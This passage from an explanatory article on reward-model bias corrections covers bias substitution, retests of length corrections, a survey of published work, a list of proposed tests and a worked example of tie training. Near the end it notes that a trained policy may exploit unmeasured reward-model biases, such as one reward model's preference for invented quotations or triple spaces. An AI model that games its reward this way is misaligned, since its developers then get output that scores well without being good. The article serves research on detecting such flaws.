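| 0 | 0.5 | Quality falls, confidence stays the same | Overcorrection |

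By this definition, any change in another bias counts as substitution when quality doesn't improve. In the third row, confidence falls. It would rise, as it did with Llama, if longer responses were less confident. The label alone doesn't show that one bias has replaced another, so it is important to report the direction of the change.

The proof does not apply when the audit responses come from the reference policy itself and β is known, because researchers can then reweight the responses to estimate what the trained policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable if training leads to responses that the reference policy rarely writes.

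Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections for length on five reward models, each of which chose the best of 64 responses to a prompt. The first, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. Across all the responses to a set of general prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But the reward model chooses among responses to the same prompt, and there the average rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The chosen responses got worse with two reward models and better with two others, by less than two percentage points in each case. On mathematics problems, accuracy with one reward model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

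The second correction removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation. It brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five models and improved the chosen responses for four of them. Three of the researchers who ran this comparison, Fein, Lamparth and Kochenderfer, had helped develop the correction, so an independent comparison would be useful.

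Most published work lacks the measurements needed to detect such problems. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, in two cases only when the researchers retested the method. Another 12 reported that the trained policy's responses improved, but not how the policy changed on a stated list of other biases. The remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of the policy's responses. None of the 30 reported enough to certify that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

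### The proposed tests

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on the responses that it leads to:

1. Use the original and corrected reward models to train a policy briefly or to choose the best of several responses. Compare the quality of the results with a measure that is independent of the reward model.
2. Measure other biases in the same responses, including at least length, confidence and flattery.
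3. Report how much the correction changes the spread of the reward scores. Halving every score leaves all rankings the same, but it has the same effect on training as doubling β.
4. Repeat the test with at least two reference policies of different origins, because the outcome can depend on the starting policy.
5. If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, it probably removed useful information.
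6. If the correction was fitted to audit data, fit it again to data from a different source, such as human instead of machine labels, and compare the outcomes.

Passing these tests shows only that none of the measured biases got worse. A policy may still exploit an unmeasured bias, and some are hard to anticipate. A separate audit found that the reward model in the GRPO experiment favoured responses with invented quotations or triple spaces between words. Even so, the first two tests would have revealed the Llama model's overconfidence, whereas its length and MMLU scores alone suggested success.

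### Whether tie training would pass

Neither paper on tie training ran these tests. Both measured how accurately a model ranks pairs of pre-written responses, not what the trained policies write. The check with the pattern removed in *Selective Tie Learning* can reveal a reversed shortcut, but only for the features that the researchers varied. Lamparth and colleagues proved their impossibility result only for corrections applied to a reward, though they expect it to extend to methods that change the data, such as tie training. Their tests apply whether or not it does, because the tests compare only the policies before and after the correction.

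The equation for the log-linear policy suggests that the answer depends on how the ties are made. Suppose the preferred response is the longer one in 80% of pairs and the more heavily formatted one in 80%, the same response has both features in 75%, and quality plays no part. Half of the final training data are ties, with differences as large as those in ordinary pairs:

| Training data | Weight on length, in units of 2/β | Weight on formatting, in units of 2/β |
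|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| With ties that differ only in length | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| With ties that differ in both, independently | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Training on ties that vary only length causes bias substitution, because the model then uses formatting to predict some of the preferences it previously predicted from length. Ties that vary both length and formatting reduce reliance on both. The hotel ties changed all the known spurious features together, so those experiments had little chance of revealing a substitution. With natural preference data, a developer would have to vary every plausible artefact without changing quality, then check the policy's own responses for any artefacts the ties left out.
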